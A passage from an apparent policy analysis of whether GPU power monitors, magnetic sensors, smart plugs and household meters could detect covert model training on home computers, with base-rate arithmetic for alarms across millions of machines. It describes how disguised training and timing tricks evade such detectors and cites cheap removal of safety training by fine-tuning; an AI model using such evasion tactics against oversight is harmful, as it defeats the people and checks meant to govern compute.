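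The same behaviour would probably make the monitor useless for a home user, though this is an inference, as Kimpson tested no home computers or games. Home users don't agree to run only certain programs, and a new game would set off the alarm until somebody had recorded it. One recording might not be enough. A reference taken from a few minutes of one job flagged 29% of the same job on other days, so Kimpson recommends recording over several sessions. Each new game, and perhaps each large update, could need several sessions of recording too.

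The owner would also control the computer while the reference was being made. Kimpson found that if the reference includes training, the monitor can start to miss hidden training while raising no alarms on permitted work, so nobody would notice the failure. The proposed remedy is for inspectors to witness the recordings and regularly test the monitor with known examples of training. A company might accept those visits as a condition of running a data centre, but a household is very unlikely to accept them in order to own a graphics card.

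### A magnetic sensor on the case

Clamping a probe around the supply cable requires opening the computer, and a laptop has no separate GPU cable to clamp. A magnetic sensor on the outside of the case is easier to fit. In *MagTracer*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) used one to detect cryptojacking, in which malware secretly mines cryptocurrency on somebody else's GPU. They tested 14 consumer cards from Nvidia and AMD, from the GTX 1060 to the RTX 3070. Their prototype cost about $40, including about $3 for the sensor.

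It detected mining in 98.6% of recordings on average, each about one second long, with a false-positive rate below 0.7% on every card. It did so well partly because mining has a rhythm that Xiao and colleagues could calculate from the card's specifications. The GPU works through its guesses (hashes) in large groups, and each new group causes a peak in the magnetic field:

mining frequency = hashes per second ÷ hashes computed at once

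A GTX 1080 Ti computes about 33 million hashes a second in batches of about 22,400, so the peaks should come about 1,473 times a second. The sensor found a peak near 1.5 kHz. When the detector searched one broad frequency range for all cards, instead of a separate range for each, the average false-positive rate rose from 0.31% to 2.42%.

Nobody could calculate a frequency for training this way from the card alone, because the length of a step depends on the model, the batch size and the software. A training detector would need a different signature, such as the dip during the optimizer update. The sensor may be fast enough to detect that, since it took 38,400 samples a second, close to the lowest rate at which Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier still worked. But a magnetic sensor on the case also picks up the processor, the power supply and other parts, and nobody in these studies tried to find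 an optimizer update through that noise.

Xiao and colleagues already have recordings that could help show whether an outside sensor can distinguish training from games on consumer cards. Their 57,820 recordings of non-mining work include 11 game and graphics tasks and 13 deep-learning training tasks. They treated both groups as harmless and separated them only from mining. Fitting a classifier to separate the two groups from each other would be a first test that needs no new recordings.

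Their other results give some idea of the problems it would face:

- **New cards.** A detector fitted only on the GTX 1080 Ti caught 83.3% of mining on the other 13 cards on average, but only 49% on the RTX 3070.
- **Distance.** Through a metal side panel it still caught over 91% of mining from 24 cm away, and through a plastic one over 98% from 28 cm. Beyond that it became unreliable.
- **Shared use.** When a demanding game ran at the same time and took most of the GPU, detection of mining fell below 50%.

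*MagTracer* also depends on the owner leaving the sensor in place. Owners it protects from malware have no reason to move the sensor, but someone trying to hide training from the authorities would have a strong reason to.

### A smart plug on a home desktop

A smart plug can measure a computer's power use without access to the inside of the machine, and many people already own one. Rahman and Tajdari plugged their RTX 5080 desktop into a Tapo P115, an ordinary consumer model, and logged the wall power once a second alongside the NVML readings. Their 49 runs covered an idle machine, 12 ordinary workloads and 36 cases of disguised training, and produced 13,571 pairs of readings. The two timestamps in each pair differed by a median of 78 milliseconds. Of these power studies, only theirs tested a wall meter on a home desktop.

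Over the 13 undisguised runs, the two readings were related roughly by

wall power ≈ 0.97 × GPU power + 76 watts.

The 76 watts went to the rest of the computer. The plug's readings followed the GPU's power fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.895, but the formula's predictions were typically off by about 38 watts. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* cites Nvidia documentation that suggests an error of about 5% in NVML's power readings, or 15 watts for a card using 300 watts. Much of the scatter therefore probably came from changes elsewhere in the computer.

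The plug also recorded activity that NVML cannot measure. In ordinary AI and scientific work, the parts of the computer other than the GPU used 68 to 80 watts. In four families of disguised training they used 180 to 230 watts, because the disguises kept the main processor busy. The disguises therefore increased the power drawn at the wall even as they made the GPU's own readings look less like training. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a system using both the plug and NVML would catch some evasion that NVML alone misses.

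A busy processor on a home computer is weak evidence that someone is hiding training, because games also use the processor heavily. The plug test included no games. Rahman and Tajdari also report no classifier that used the plug's data, so there is no detection rate or false-positive rate for a smart plug, with or without NVML.

The plug might be more useful for checking whether the NVML readings are genuine. If the owner's software reports that the GPU is using 150 watts, the formula predicts a plug reading of about 222 watts. If the card is actually using 350 watts, the plug will show about 416, and the difference is five times the typical error. A busy processor could account for much of that gap, so someone would have to investigate. The check would also miss a fake recording of a game that used about as much power as the training did. It works less well on a laptop, because the wall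 socket also charges the battery and the laptop can run for hours on battery power.

### From a data centre's meter to a household's

Kimpson and colleagues placed their simulated meter much further from the chip, on the power supply of a whole data centre. Their detector checks for the regular rise and fall in power that training steps cause.

It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. The contrast of a frequency is how far it stands out from the others in the same frame. The detector then searches for the path through the frames, with one frequency in each, that has the highest score:

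score = (sum of contrasts − penalties for changes in frequency) ÷ number of frames

A training run whose steps gradually slow down still gets a high score, because the path can follow the changing frequency at a small penalty. Random fluctuations score lower because their strongest frequency jumps from frame to frame. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs. A simpler test for one fixed frequency caught 98% when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% when it drifted by a typical 0.4 Hz.

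Disguises made runs harder to detect, but over a simulated day the method still caught at least 87% of those using the most effective disguises, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In small training experiments, those disguises increased the computation needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267%.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, and at one every two seconds the detector did no better than chance. Averaging does its damage because it cancels any rhythm that fits evenly into the averaging period. If power varies f times a second and each reading is an average over τ seconds, the share of the variation that remains is

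|sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|.

For one training step a second and one-second averages, this is zero. The rises and falls cancel exactly, and the readings look flat.

A fast meter would help much less in a home, because the rhythm in a data centre comes from many GPUs working in step. If N GPUs speed up and pause together, the swing in total power grows in proportion to N, while unrelated fluctuations in individual cards add up only in proportion to the square root of N. With 10,000 GPUs, the training rhythm stands out from those fluctuations 100 times as clearly as with one.

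A single card also lacks the pauses for exchanging gradients that cause most of the swing in power. On one A100 using about 370 watts, Kimpson and colleagues found that training steps changed the power by only a few watts, or about 0.4%. The power used by a home computer's processor and fans can easily vary by more than that. The A100's own power management also made its power oscillate at between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever its load varied, and a detector could mistake that for slow training steps.

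This is consistent with the clear dips that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded on a single H200. Their probe sat beside the card and measured fluctuations faster than 34 cycles a second. The computer's power supply probably smooths out much of that detail before it reaches the wall, and a plug that reports once a second would miss the rest.

A household electricity meter would lose nearly all the detail. If it records one total every half hour, that total replaces the 1,800 readings NVML would have taken, so the step rhythm, the optimizer dips and the gaps between a chatbot's answers all disappear. A GPU that draws 350 watts for half an hour uses 175 watt-hours, whether it is training a model or running a game. The meter's total also includes the home's other appliances, and a 3-kilowatt kettle uses the same amount of energy in three and a half minutes.

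Total energy is weak evidence even without interference from other appliances. In a separate study of energy totals, Kimpson and colleagues assumed that the operator had declared the work and that the meter had no error. They found a schedule that could hide extra computation equal to at least 41% of what the machine could do in the declared number format. The limit fell to 5.9% only under the strictest conditions, with the inspector able to rerun the declared work at known settings. A household declares nothing, so the electricity company would have no expected total to compare with the real one. It could pick out homes that use several hundred extra watts all night, but some of their occupants would be mining cryptocurrency, rendering films, charging a car or leaving a heater on.

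## Why a small fine-tuning run is harder to detect than frontier training

A realistic training job for a home computer is a LoRA run that teaches an existing language model with 8 billion weights a new style or skill. Suppose the owner has 10 million tokens of text, roughly 80 novels. The run then takes about

4 × (8 × 10^9 weights) × (10^7 tokens) = 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP.

A card that sustains 5 × 10^13 operations a second finishes a fine-tuning run of about 3.2 × 10^17 operations in an hour and 47 minutes. A run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the revoked US executive order on AI, is about 300 million times larger and would take the same card about 63,000 years.

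### Checking the arithmetic

In a forward pass, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass takes twice as many operations, for a total of six per weight per token. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) uses the same figure. LoRA skips computing gradients for the frozen weights, which is half of the backward pass, so it saves two of the six operations. The added weights need all six, but there are too few of them to change the total much.

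Some fine-tuning runs on home computers will need more than four operations per parameter per token. Many fine-tuning programs save memory by discarding activations during the forward pass and recomputing them during the backward pass. This adds an extra forward pass, which brings the total back to six operations and lengthens the example run to two hours and 40 minutes.

The assumed speed of 5 × 10^13 operations a second is about a sixth of an A100's theoretical peak, which is cautious for a good gaming card. *Puro-2B* (Chen, 2026) reports training models with about 2 billion weights from scratch on RTX 5090 cards, the best of them for less than $6,900 of computing. If that model was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the most used for any model in the collection, its training took about 1.7 × 10^22 operations, or 2.4 × 10^18 per dollar. At the assumed speed, each dollar would have had to buy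 more than 13 hours on a card. That is about 7 cents an hour, which would barely cover the electricity, so the cards must have run faster, though they had the advantage of 8-bit arithmetic. A gaming laptop may be several times slower than the assumed speed, but even at a quarter of it the example takes about seven hours.

### Why memory use looks like inference

Full fine-tuning of the same model would not fit on any gaming card. In a common set-up, each weight needs 16 bytes of memory:

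- 2 bytes for the weight in 16-bit form
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a 32-bit copy of the weight, so that rounding doesn't wipe out small updates
- 8 bytes for the optimizer's two running averages

For 8 billion weights that makes 128 GB, before counting any activations. An RTX 5090 has 32 GB.

LoRA needs far less memory. If the owner compresses the frozen weights to 4 bits each, they take 4 GB. If the run adds 40 million weights, or 0.5% of the original number, these need another 0.64 GB at 16 bytes each. Activations might add a few more gigabytes, depending on the batch size, so a card with 12 or 16 GB should be enough.

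A chatbot that runs the same compressed model also needs 4 GB for the weights, plus some space for the conversation so far. Without compression, the weights alone take 16 GB. Chatting with the uncompressed model may therefore use more memory than training the compressed one.

### Why the update is so brief

Power dips during an optimizer update, and the dip lasts longer when the update changes more weights. The optimizer moves about 28 bytes per weight. On a card that moves a trillion bytes a second, updating all 8 billion weights of a model would take at least 0.22 seconds, if they fit in the card's memory. Updating 40 million weights takes about a thousandth of a second.

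Real LoRA updates last longer than this minimum, probably because the GPU processes hundreds of small matrices one after another. The hidden updates that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded on an H200 took about 50 milliseconds. With batches of 4,096 tokens, each step in the home example lasts about 2.6 seconds, so a 50-millisecond dip would take up about 2% of the step.

Gradient accumulation also makes the dips rarer. If the home training run updates its weights after every fourth batch, the updates come about ten seconds apart, and roughly half of all five-second windows contain no update.

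### Energy per token is a poor guide

Rahman and Tajdari describe energy as an unavoidable constraint on training a model, because training uses three times as much energy per token as inference. LoRA needs four operations for every two in inference, so it uses closer to twice as much energy per token, unless the program recomputes its activations.

Both ratios compare training with reading a prompt. A home chatbot also spends much of its time generating text, and memory speed limits how fast it can do this. For each token, it must read 4 GB of weights, which takes at least 4 milliseconds at a trillion bytes a second. The LoRA run processes a token in 0.64 milliseconds. If the card draws similar power in both cases, generating a token uses about six times as much energy as training on one. This rough estimate suggests that the energy rule could give the wrong result in a home.

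Reinforcement learning blurs the difference further. In this kind of fine-tuning, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains that writing the attempts takes more GPU time than the backward pass, because memory speed limits how fast the model can write. In INTELLECT-2, a run that the company Prime Intellect spread over more than 800 machines, the machines writing attempts did four times as much computing as those doing the training.

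A home computer doing reinforcement learning would spend most of its time on inference, even if its owner weren't trying to hide the training. Its workload would resemble the mixture of LoRA and inference that is hardest for existing classifiers to detect. Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp list reinforcement learning among their training workloads, so nobody knows how often their classifiers would miss it.

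### What else the small run lacks

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives figures for a very large run. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1-405B, and reported on 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. The energy estimates below assume 700 watts for each H100 and 350 watts for the gaming card.

| What an observer could look for | LoRA run at home | Llama 3.1-405B |
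|---|---|---|
| Traffic between GPUs | None | Constant, among 16,384 GPUs |
| Length | 1 hour 47 minutes | At least 54 days |
| Energy used by the GPUs | 0.6 kilowatt-hours | About 15 million kilowatt-hours |
| Site | A desk | A data centre drawing more than 11 megawatts |

Rahman considers frontier data centres impossible to hide, because power-grid records and satellite images reveal them. An inspector can find the building and then investigate what its chips are doing. The home fine-tuning run uses only as much energy as a 3-kilowatt kettle does in 12 minutes, so an inspector has no reason to pick out that house.

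A classifier also has far more chances to detect the large run. With a 30-second window starting every 15 seconds, 54 days on 16,384 GPUs produce about five billion windows, and convincing evidence from a small share of the chips would be enough. The fine-tuning run at home produces about 425 windows. These help less than 425 independent windows would, because the steps of one run are so alike that a classifier that misjudges one window will probably misjudge most of the others.

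Many fine-tuning jobs are even smaller. Training on a thousand examples of 500 tokens each would take a little over five minutes and produce about 20 windows. Several of them would fall in the first minute, which was the least informative part of the job in the MIT Supercloud tests.

### What disguise costs at each scale

Gargiulo and Kulp found that disguising a training run cut its speed by 28 to 69%, so the run would take 1.4 to 3.2 times as long.

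Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models tested, is the same size as the model in the home example. The LoRA-based disguise cut its training speed by 64.7% compared with full fine-tuning. At the assumed speed, an undisguised full run on 10 million tokens would take two hours and 40 minutes, so the disguised run would take about seven and a half hours. That is more than four times as long as plain LoRA, but the owner could still run it overnight. The electricity would cost about 50 cents at 20 cents a kilowatt-hour.

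The same slowdown would be prohibitively expensive for a frontier developer. Seferis and Fist estimate that a frontier run costs around $100 million and typically takes about 100 days. A 64.7% cut in training speed would stretch the run to 283 days, or require nearly three times as many chips to finish on time.

The delay matters because other developers keep improving. Rahman estimates the longest sensible training run with

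T = 1 ÷ (g₁ + g₂ + g₃),

where the three terms are the continuous yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. Each year, a dollar buys 1.37 times as much computing, software becomes three times as efficient, and spending on the largest runs grows 3.5 times. This gives a limit of about four and a half months. A developer whose run takes longer would do better to start later with newer chips and methods. The disguised run would take more than twice that long, and even the mildest disguise would stretch 100 days to 139, slightly past the limit.

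Rahman and Tajdari conclude that disguising training isn't worthwhile at frontier scale. By the same reasoning, disguise is little burden for people training at home, because they aren't racing a competitor. Most people who fine-tune models at home have no reason to hide it today, but a rule that restricted them would give them one.

### Many home machines training one model

One home machine can't reach a frontier threshold, but thousands together might. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish distributed training, which spans several computing clusters, from decentralised training, which uses computers that a community contributes. They warn that both could make training harder to detect and shut down.

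The main technical obstacle is slow home internet connections. Epoch AI calculates that training a model with 671 billion weights at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second would take 5,000 years if participants exchanged gradients after every step, as GPUs in a data centre do. Developers get around this by letting each participant train a separate copy of the model for many steps. Participants then exchange compressed records of how their weights have changed, average them, and continue from the result. In early experiments with this method, called DiLoCo, participants could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality.

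Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used a later version of the method for what they describe as the largest run of this kind. They trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. At least 70 participants contributed, about 17 at a time. However, each was expected to have at least eight B200 data-centre GPUs, so this was not a network of home computers.

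*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that. Over 40 days, 330 machines took part in the run, most of them with consumer GPUs on ordinary internet connections, and owners joined and left throughout. Agora splits the model between machines, so no single card has to hold all of it. Hobbyists are trying smaller versions of the idea. CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1* is an untrained model with about 657 million weights that volunteers can download and train together on their own computers.

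At the speed assumed above, one gaming card would need about 300 years to match Covenant-72B. Splitting the work among 10,000 cards would reduce that to 11 days if it caused no loss of efficiency, but in practice the loss would be large. Epoch AI reports that going from one participant to eight reduces quality as much as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation, and the run would take a little over two months.

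Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' home computers, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second. A training network with that capacity could do about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, which is above the European Union's threshold. But Epoch AI thinks such networks are unlikely to catch up with frontier developers this decade. In late 2025, the networks' largest training runs used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest frontier models, though that computation was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier.

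### What traffic a shared run produces

Participants in Covenant-72B computed for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results. Each participant compressed its contribution 146-fold, uploaded the resulting 2 GB or so, and downloaded up to 20 contributions, or about 40 GB. Lidin and colleagues give a download limit of 500 megabits a second, but 40 GB would take more than ten minutes at that speed. The 70 seconds would make sense if the limit applied to each of a participant's eight GPUs.

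A home that joined a run like this would download well over a terabyte a day in regular bursts, which its internet provider would very likely notice. Training a smaller model produces much less conspicuous traffic. With the same compression, a contribution to CrowdGPT's model would be about 18 MB, the size of a few photos. Agora's traffic probably follows a different pattern, because machines that each hold part of a model have to exchange data for every batch, not just every 20 minutes.

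Rahman considers internet monitoring a weak check because encryption hides the content and an ordinary household connection can carry the traffic. A detector on the computer itself might do better. A computer in a DiLoCo-style run performs complete training steps for days or weeks, with a pause and a burst of traffic at regular intervals, so the run should be easier to spot than a short LoRA job. The evidence for this is indirect, because Rahman and Tajdari tested single machines, not groups connected over the internet.

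### Adding up the pieces of a split run

Finding one participant doesn't reveal the size of the whole run. Seferis and Fist study this problem for cloud companies and call it "compute structuring". They compare it to splitting a large bank transfer into smaller ones that each stay below the reporting limit. A developer could divide a run into stages and give each to a different cloud company, or have several companies' machines train in parallel.

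In one method, each company first sorts its own customers' jobs by checking three figures against thresholds: the total number of operations, the operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. A job that exceeds all three thresholds counts as training, and one that exceeds one or two counts as potential training. The method then adds up a customer's suspicious jobs if they ran one after another, or if they ran in parallel and exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the total crosses the legal threshold, an inspector investigates further.

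Seferis and Fist argue that developers can't defeat this kind of detection by disguising a training job, because they can add activity to the job but can't remove the operations that training needs. The one exception they identify is a run whose parts can train with almost no communication between them. For example, a developer might train several specialised models separately and merge them at the end.

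The argument depends on conditions that hold reasonably well in the cloud. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training, that these companies know who their customers are, and that they report large jobs to a central body. They also accept frequent false alarms because they consider it cheap to inspect a few large customers.

The owner of a home computer is also its host, so nobody else sorts the jobs. The thresholds wouldn't help either. Seferis and Fist suggest that, for a legal limit of 10^26 operations, companies start looking at a job once it reaches 10^24. A gaming card training nonstop for a year would do about 1.6 × 10^21, some 600 times less, so it would pass as harmless on that measure. Their method also adds up jobs separately for each customer, so it would not combine the jobs of 330 volunteers with different names. To work for homes, it would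 need a reliable classifier on every machine and somebody to collect and match the results.

### What small runs can achieve in 2026

Chen's project shows how cheap it has become to train a small model from scratch. Its best model cost less than $6,900 to train and performs nearly as well as Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Chen estimates that training Llama-3.2-3B, which is only somewhat larger, cost over $1.5 million. But at the speed assumed here, Chen's project would still take a single home graphics card more than ten years.

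Extensive fine-tuning of a large model is also impractical on a single consumer graphics card. Lidin and colleagues turned Covenant-72B into a chatbot by fine-tuning it on 14.8 billion tokens. This took only about 1% as much computation as the original training, but it would take one such card around four years.

One graphics card can adapt a model overnight if someone else has already trained it, and on a small dataset LoRA usually works nearly as well as full fine-tuning. Most of the resulting model's ability comes from the original developer's training, which a detector in the home could not have recorded.

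A small fine-tuning run can still change a model in ways that matter. Seferis and Fist cite earlier work in which researchers cheaply removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 13B, a model whose weights anyone could download. They say their own method doesn't address this case. They saw it mainly as a future problem, because they considered the open models of 2024, around the Llama 3 generation, arguably safe even without safety training. That judgement needs revisiting with every stronger open model, because the cost of a LoRA run depends on the model's size and the amount of data, not on the model's capabilities.

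## Setting the alarm threshold for millions of machines

A classifier estimates the probability that a GPU is training, and raises an alarm if the estimate reaches a chosen threshold. A low threshold catches nearly all training but also flags a lot of other work, and raising it reduces both. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to choose a low threshold, and a cloud company to choose a high one to avoid flagging legitimate customers. A home detector also has to lean towards a high threshold, because nearly all the machines it monitors won't be training.

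### One hundred million machines

Suppose a detector covers 100 million home computers, and 1 in 1,000 of them trains a model on a given day. Suppose also that it makes one decision per machine per day, with the 98.9% recall and 3.06% false positive rate that Rahman and Tajdari published for their classifier.

- It flags 98,900 of the 100,000 machines that train.
- It also flags about 3.06 million of the 99.9 million that don't.

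Only about 3 flags in 100 are right. A detector that never raised an alarm would be correct about more machines (99.9%, against 96.9%).

The general formula is

precision = πr ÷ (πr + (1 − π)f),

where precision is the share of flags that are right, π is the share of machines that train, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. The same classifier had a precision of 97.39% in Rahman and Tajdari's test, because about 54% of their windows must have come from training, going by their other figures. Recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on π, so a chart of one against the other (a ROC curve) can look excellent for a detector whose flags are mostly wrong. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites earlier work on this difference.

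The same problem arises in computer security. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for intrusion-detection software, because break-ins are so rare.

For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1% (98,900 ÷ 99.9 million), roughly one-thirtieth of the published rate. For 90% of flags to be correct, it would have to be about 0.011%.

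Raising the threshold would lower the false-alarm rate, but Rahman and Tajdari don't report how much recall would be left. They also recorded only 537 runs that weren't training, which is too few to confirm a very low rate. Even if a stricter classifier flagged none of them, the true rate could still be as high as 0.56% at 95% confidence. Gargiulo and Kulp's extra rule for LoRA added no false alarms on 420 recordings, but they used those same recordings to set its threshold. Even setting that problem aside, the rule could still add false alarms at a rate of up to 0.7%, or 700,000 homes a day.

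The scores also need correcting. Rahman and Tajdari weighted their fitting data so that training and other work counted equally, so a score of 0.9 means odds of nine to one only if half of all windows are training. In the example, the starting odds are 1 to 999, so the corrected odds are 9 to 999, or a chance of about 0.9%. A window needs a score of 0.999 to have an even chance of being training. With 400 trees, the votes against training must then total less than half of one tree's vote.

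Someone would also have to check the flags. If each check took ten minutes, 3.06 million a day would occupy about 64,000 people full-time. The European Union already uses an algorithm to screen air passengers' booking records. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) doubts that this system could cope with false-positive rates above 10%, because it relies on officers to inspect passengers individually.

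### From windows to whole days

The example overstates the detector's performance in one respect, because the 3.06% applies to a 30-second window, not to a day. A computer used for four hours fills 480 non-overlapping windows. If each window had an independent 3.06% chance of a false flag, only about 33 of the 99.9 million machines would avoid one over the four hours.

A detector therefore has to combine windows before it raises an alarm. Kimpson required three flagged windows out of five. If errors are independent, any one group of five has about a 0.027% chance of causing a false alarm. But a four-hour evening contains 96 such groups, so about 2.6% of machines would still set off a false alarm, close to the example's starting rate.

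Stricter rules wrongly flag fewer machines if the classifier's errors in different windows are independent, but the errors may be correlated. A classifier that mistakes a particular renderer for training in one window will probably make the same mistake in the next. At the opposite extreme from independence, 3.06% of machines would run a program that the classifier misreads all evening, and the classifier would make no errors on the other machines. The table gives the number of machines wrongly flagged in an evening under each assumption.

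| Rule, using 30-second windows | Errors independent | Same programs always misread | Shortest run it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 1 window | Nearly all 99.9 million | 3.06 million | 30 seconds |
| 3 of 5 | 2.6 million | 3.06 million | 90 seconds |
| 5 of 5 | About 260 | 3.06 million | 2.5 minutes |
| 30 of 40 | None | 3.06 million | 15 minutes |

If the same programs always cause the errors, waiting longer before raising an alarm doesn't help, and the same owners get a false alarm every day. The little evidence available suggests that this is the case. In Kimpson's test, one version of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier wrongly flagged every window in which the model was processing a prompt, but none in which it was generating an answer.

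Waiting removes brief confusions, such as a loading screen that resembles the start of a training run. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models the trade-off for systems that flag a person after a certain number of matches. As the required number rises, false positives start to fall very quickly, while true positives hold steady at first and then fall too. For a training detector, the matches are flagged windows, and short runs produce few of them. A rule that requires 15 minutes of flagged windows would catch the LoRA run of an hour and 47 minutes described earlier, but it could never catch the five-minute run on a thousand examples. An owner who knew the rule could also evade it by saving the model every ten minutes and playing a game for a while before resuming training.

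Kimpson and colleagues use a more flexible rule in their data-centre simulation. They compare each five-minute window with 5,000 windows from a facility without a large training run, and let p be roughly the share of those that look at least as much like training. Each window then contributes a factor of

e = 1 ÷ (2√p),

and the detector raises an alarm when the product of all the factors so far exceeds 1,000. An ordinary window with p = 0.5 contributes 0.71, which lowers the product. A suspicious one with p = 0.01 contributes 5, so five of those in a row are enough. The highest possible factor is about 35, so even the most obvious training needs two windows, or ten minutes.

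This rule caught at least 87% of the best-disguised runs within a day. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, a rate of 0.15%. At that rate, the home example would produce about 150,000 false flags and at most 100,000 true ones, so up to 40% of flags would be correct. That is much better than 3%, but home machines are unlikely to match it. The rule's guarantee also depends on false alarms in different windows being independent, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that they may not be in a real facility.

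The simulated runs also lasted all day, while a home user might play games before training. Two hours of ordinary windows would typically lower the product to about 0.01, and training with p = 0.01 would then take 40 minutes to set off the alarm instead of 25.

### One alarm in 8.8 hours

Kimpson's current monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, which seems tolerable when inspecting a single GPU. At that rate, 100 million home computers, each used for four hours a day, would produce about 45 million false alarms daily, from about 36 million different machines. If 100,000 of those computers were used for training that day, only about one alarm in 450 would be correct, even if the monitor caught them all.

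The rate used here is very uncertain because it is based on one alarm, which occurred while the GPU was idle. Kimpson puts the upper limit for idle time at 0.6 alarms an hour, about five times that rate. On a home computer, programs missing from the list of permitted work would trigger many more alarms.

Kimpson ran a second monitor, a classifier specifically for detecting training, on the same recordings. This is closer to what a home detector would need. It raised no alarms in 8.35 hours of idling or 57 minutes of non-AI work, but it raised three in less than half an hour of text generation. At that rate, a million people using a chatbot at home for an hour each would set off about six million alarms.

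Part of the trouble was Kimpson's rule for setting the threshold, which was to pick the score that 5% of permitted windows exceeded. The classifier gave 98.8% of those windows a score of exactly zero, so the threshold was also zero. One vote for training among 500 trees was then enough to flag a window that the classifier had already identified as AI. A higher threshold would probably remove many of these alarms, so anyone who sets a threshold this way should check the scores as well as the percentage.

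For half the alarms in the home example to be true, a detector could raise only one false alarm in about 4,000 hours of use. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 12,000 hours of recordings with no false alarms. A hundred volunteers could supply these in 120 hours each, but none of them could train models, and their homes would cover only a small part of the games and graphics cards in use.

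### Lawful work a detector would flag

Many of the correct flags would also lead to people who have done nothing wrong. For example, *Virtual Urbanism* (2026), a study of the character of Tokyo's neighbourhoods, trained nine LoRAs, one for each area, so that an image generator could imitate local streets. Each LoRA took about four hours on a single RTX 3080, a gaming card. The training ran more than long enough to set off an alarm under any of the rules above.

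Students who train a small network for a course would also trigger the alarm, although many of their runs may be too short to meet the stricter rules. An application that adapts a speech or photo model to its user on the user's machine would trigger it too, and the user may not know that any training took place.

Among jobs that involve no training, the most likely to cause false alarms are long and repetitive ones, such as upscaling a collection of old videos, running a simulation or generating a queue of images. Kimpson and colleagues add inference on large batches, which repeats the same passes and may have a rhythm similar to that of training. At home, this could be a program labelling every photo in a family's collection.

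Rahman and Tajdari's 3.06% false-positive rate is an average over the jobs they happened to record, so the rate in homes depends on what people run there. One badly classified program can account for most of the false positives. If 1 machine in 100 runs such a program on a given day and the classifier always mistakes it for training, that program alone produces a million false flags, ten times the number of true ones. A designer would learn more from a separate false-positive rate for each common program than from a more precise average.

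### How common home training is

Nobody seems to have measured how many home computers train models on a given day, so 1 in 1,000 is only an assumption. The assumed rate matters a great deal, as the next table shows for the published recall and false-positive rate.

| Machines that train on a given day | Flags that are right | False-positive rate for an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.01% |
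| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 25% | 1% |

The best clue to demand comes from image generation. Runpod, a company that rents out GPUs, quotes an engineer at the image-sharing site Civitai who said that the site had trained 868,069 LoRAs on Runpod's machines in one month, or about 29,000 a day. If each had run on a different home computer among the 100 million, about 1 machine in 3,500 would have been training on a given day. But they ran in the cloud so that users didn't need their own hardware, so the figure is better evidence of how many people want to fine-tune than of how many do it at home.

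Published models give another partial view. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) puts the number of LoRAs on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the hundreds of thousands. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026) cites a snapshot of 156,438 repositories for LoRAs and similar add-ons. These totals accumulated over years, and they leave out anything people train but don't publish. They also don't reliably show where the training happened. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on the site and found no public sign of the training hardware for more than 40% of them.

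Suitable hardware is widespread. Hugging Face (2026) reported that 297,135 users had listed their own machines on their profiles, and that the most common separate graphics card was the RTX 3060. But these users are enthusiasts who volunteered this information, and many may only run models rather than train them.

Home training will probably become more common. The market research firm SlashData found that 26% of professional developers were building AI models or infrastructure in early 2026, up from 15%, though not necessarily at home. Ríos and colleagues describe training on Apple's laptops as accessible and convenient, and AMD's *From Pretrained to Personal* (2026) promotes private fine-tuning on ordinary AI PCs. If 1 machine in 100 trained a model every day, a quarter of the flags would be correct even at today's false-positive rate. But training would then be an everyday activity, so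 a correct flag would be even weaker evidence that anything was wrong.

### Keeping the classifier up to date

A threshold that works when a detector is released may not work a year later. Nvidia doubled the speed of DLSS 5's neural network within weeks of its release, so even a recording of the same game on the same card could soon be out of date. Training changes too, and a move from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would alter the power and memory readings the classifier relies on.

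The variety of consumer hardware also makes the threshold harder to set. More than half of the users in Hugging Face's survey had a set-up outside the 100 most common. Hugging Face also counted about 5,000 users with cards that are six to nine years old, while Rahman and Tajdari tested only GPUs released since 2020. NVIDIA is now promoting RTX Spark, a new class of slim Windows PCs built for both local AI and gaming.

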